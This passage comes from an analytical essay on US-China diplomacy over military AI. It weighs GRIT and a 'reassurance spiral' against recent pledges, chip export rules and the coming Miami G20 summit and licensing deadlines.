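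Now suppose he also thought that a security-seeking government had a 60 per cent chance of issuing the November chip rule and an expansionist one a 90 per cent chance. His trust should fall to 18 per cent, slightly below where it began. These probabilities are illustrative, but the chip rule would outweigh the meetings under most plausible guesses, because an expansionist government had little reason to avoid them.

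American sceptics have a similar complaint about China. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, wants the administration to approach AI diplomacy with realistic expectations. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington now believes that its agreements on China's entry to the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage. In both, China described itself as the weaker party and won concessions. China's calls for human control of AI give sceptics little reason to reconsider, because these calls don't commit China to anything Americans could observe.

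### The case for a reassurance spiral

Freeman interprets small steps more hopefully. She proposes a "reassurance spiral", in which one country, usually the stronger, makes a modest unilateral gesture and the other responds, so that both can make riskier gestures later. She lists nine possible American steps and seven Chinese ones, and recommends starting with those that already suit the domestic politics of the country taking them.

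Some of what she recommended has happened. She suggested more frequent meetings between the leaders, and Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. She also suggested reopening military communications, and in September the two governments agreed to speed up work on this. The promises about AI have widened too, since the one made in Lima covered nuclear weapons and the one made in Shenzhen covers any major military operation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation. The 1963 hotline slightly supports this view. The test-ban treaty soon followed it, but talks on the treaty had begun years before.

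But the steps have to become more demanding, and so far they haven't. The Lima promise covered less than the Shenzhen one, but both governments published it. Freeman's method also shares the weakness of GRIT's early stages, since an expansionist government can usually take a step that suits its domestic politics as easily as any other government can. She does include some harder steps, such as the United States refraining from expanding missile defences in the Indo-Pacific, in a way China could verify, and telling China that this was a gesture of reassurance.

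Freeman rated an American attempt to reach an agreement on military AI as high-cost, because Congress supports chip controls and critics would accuse Trump of going soft. Yet the Shenzhen agreement seems to have done him little harm at home. He signed no text, and his administration had tightened the chip controls three days earlier. Both choices protected him from the criticism Freeman expected but made the agreement less convincing to China.

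Nobody has really tried GRIT or a reassurance spiral in AI. All five results came from joint meetings, whereas Osgood and Freeman both start with a step that one government takes alone, so the record can't show that such a step would fail. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, doubts that one will be possible soon. He thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

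### The Miami summit and the deadlines after it

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The trade truce expires less than four weeks later.

The chip rule gives the United States a chance to take a step of its own. The Commerce Department is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until about 17 February, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to get licences. If the United States openly licensed many of those contracts without asking for anything in return, China could verify the decision, because its companies would keep their computing power. An expansionist United States seeking the largest possible lead would be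 reluctant to do this, though one that mainly wanted the revenue might not be.
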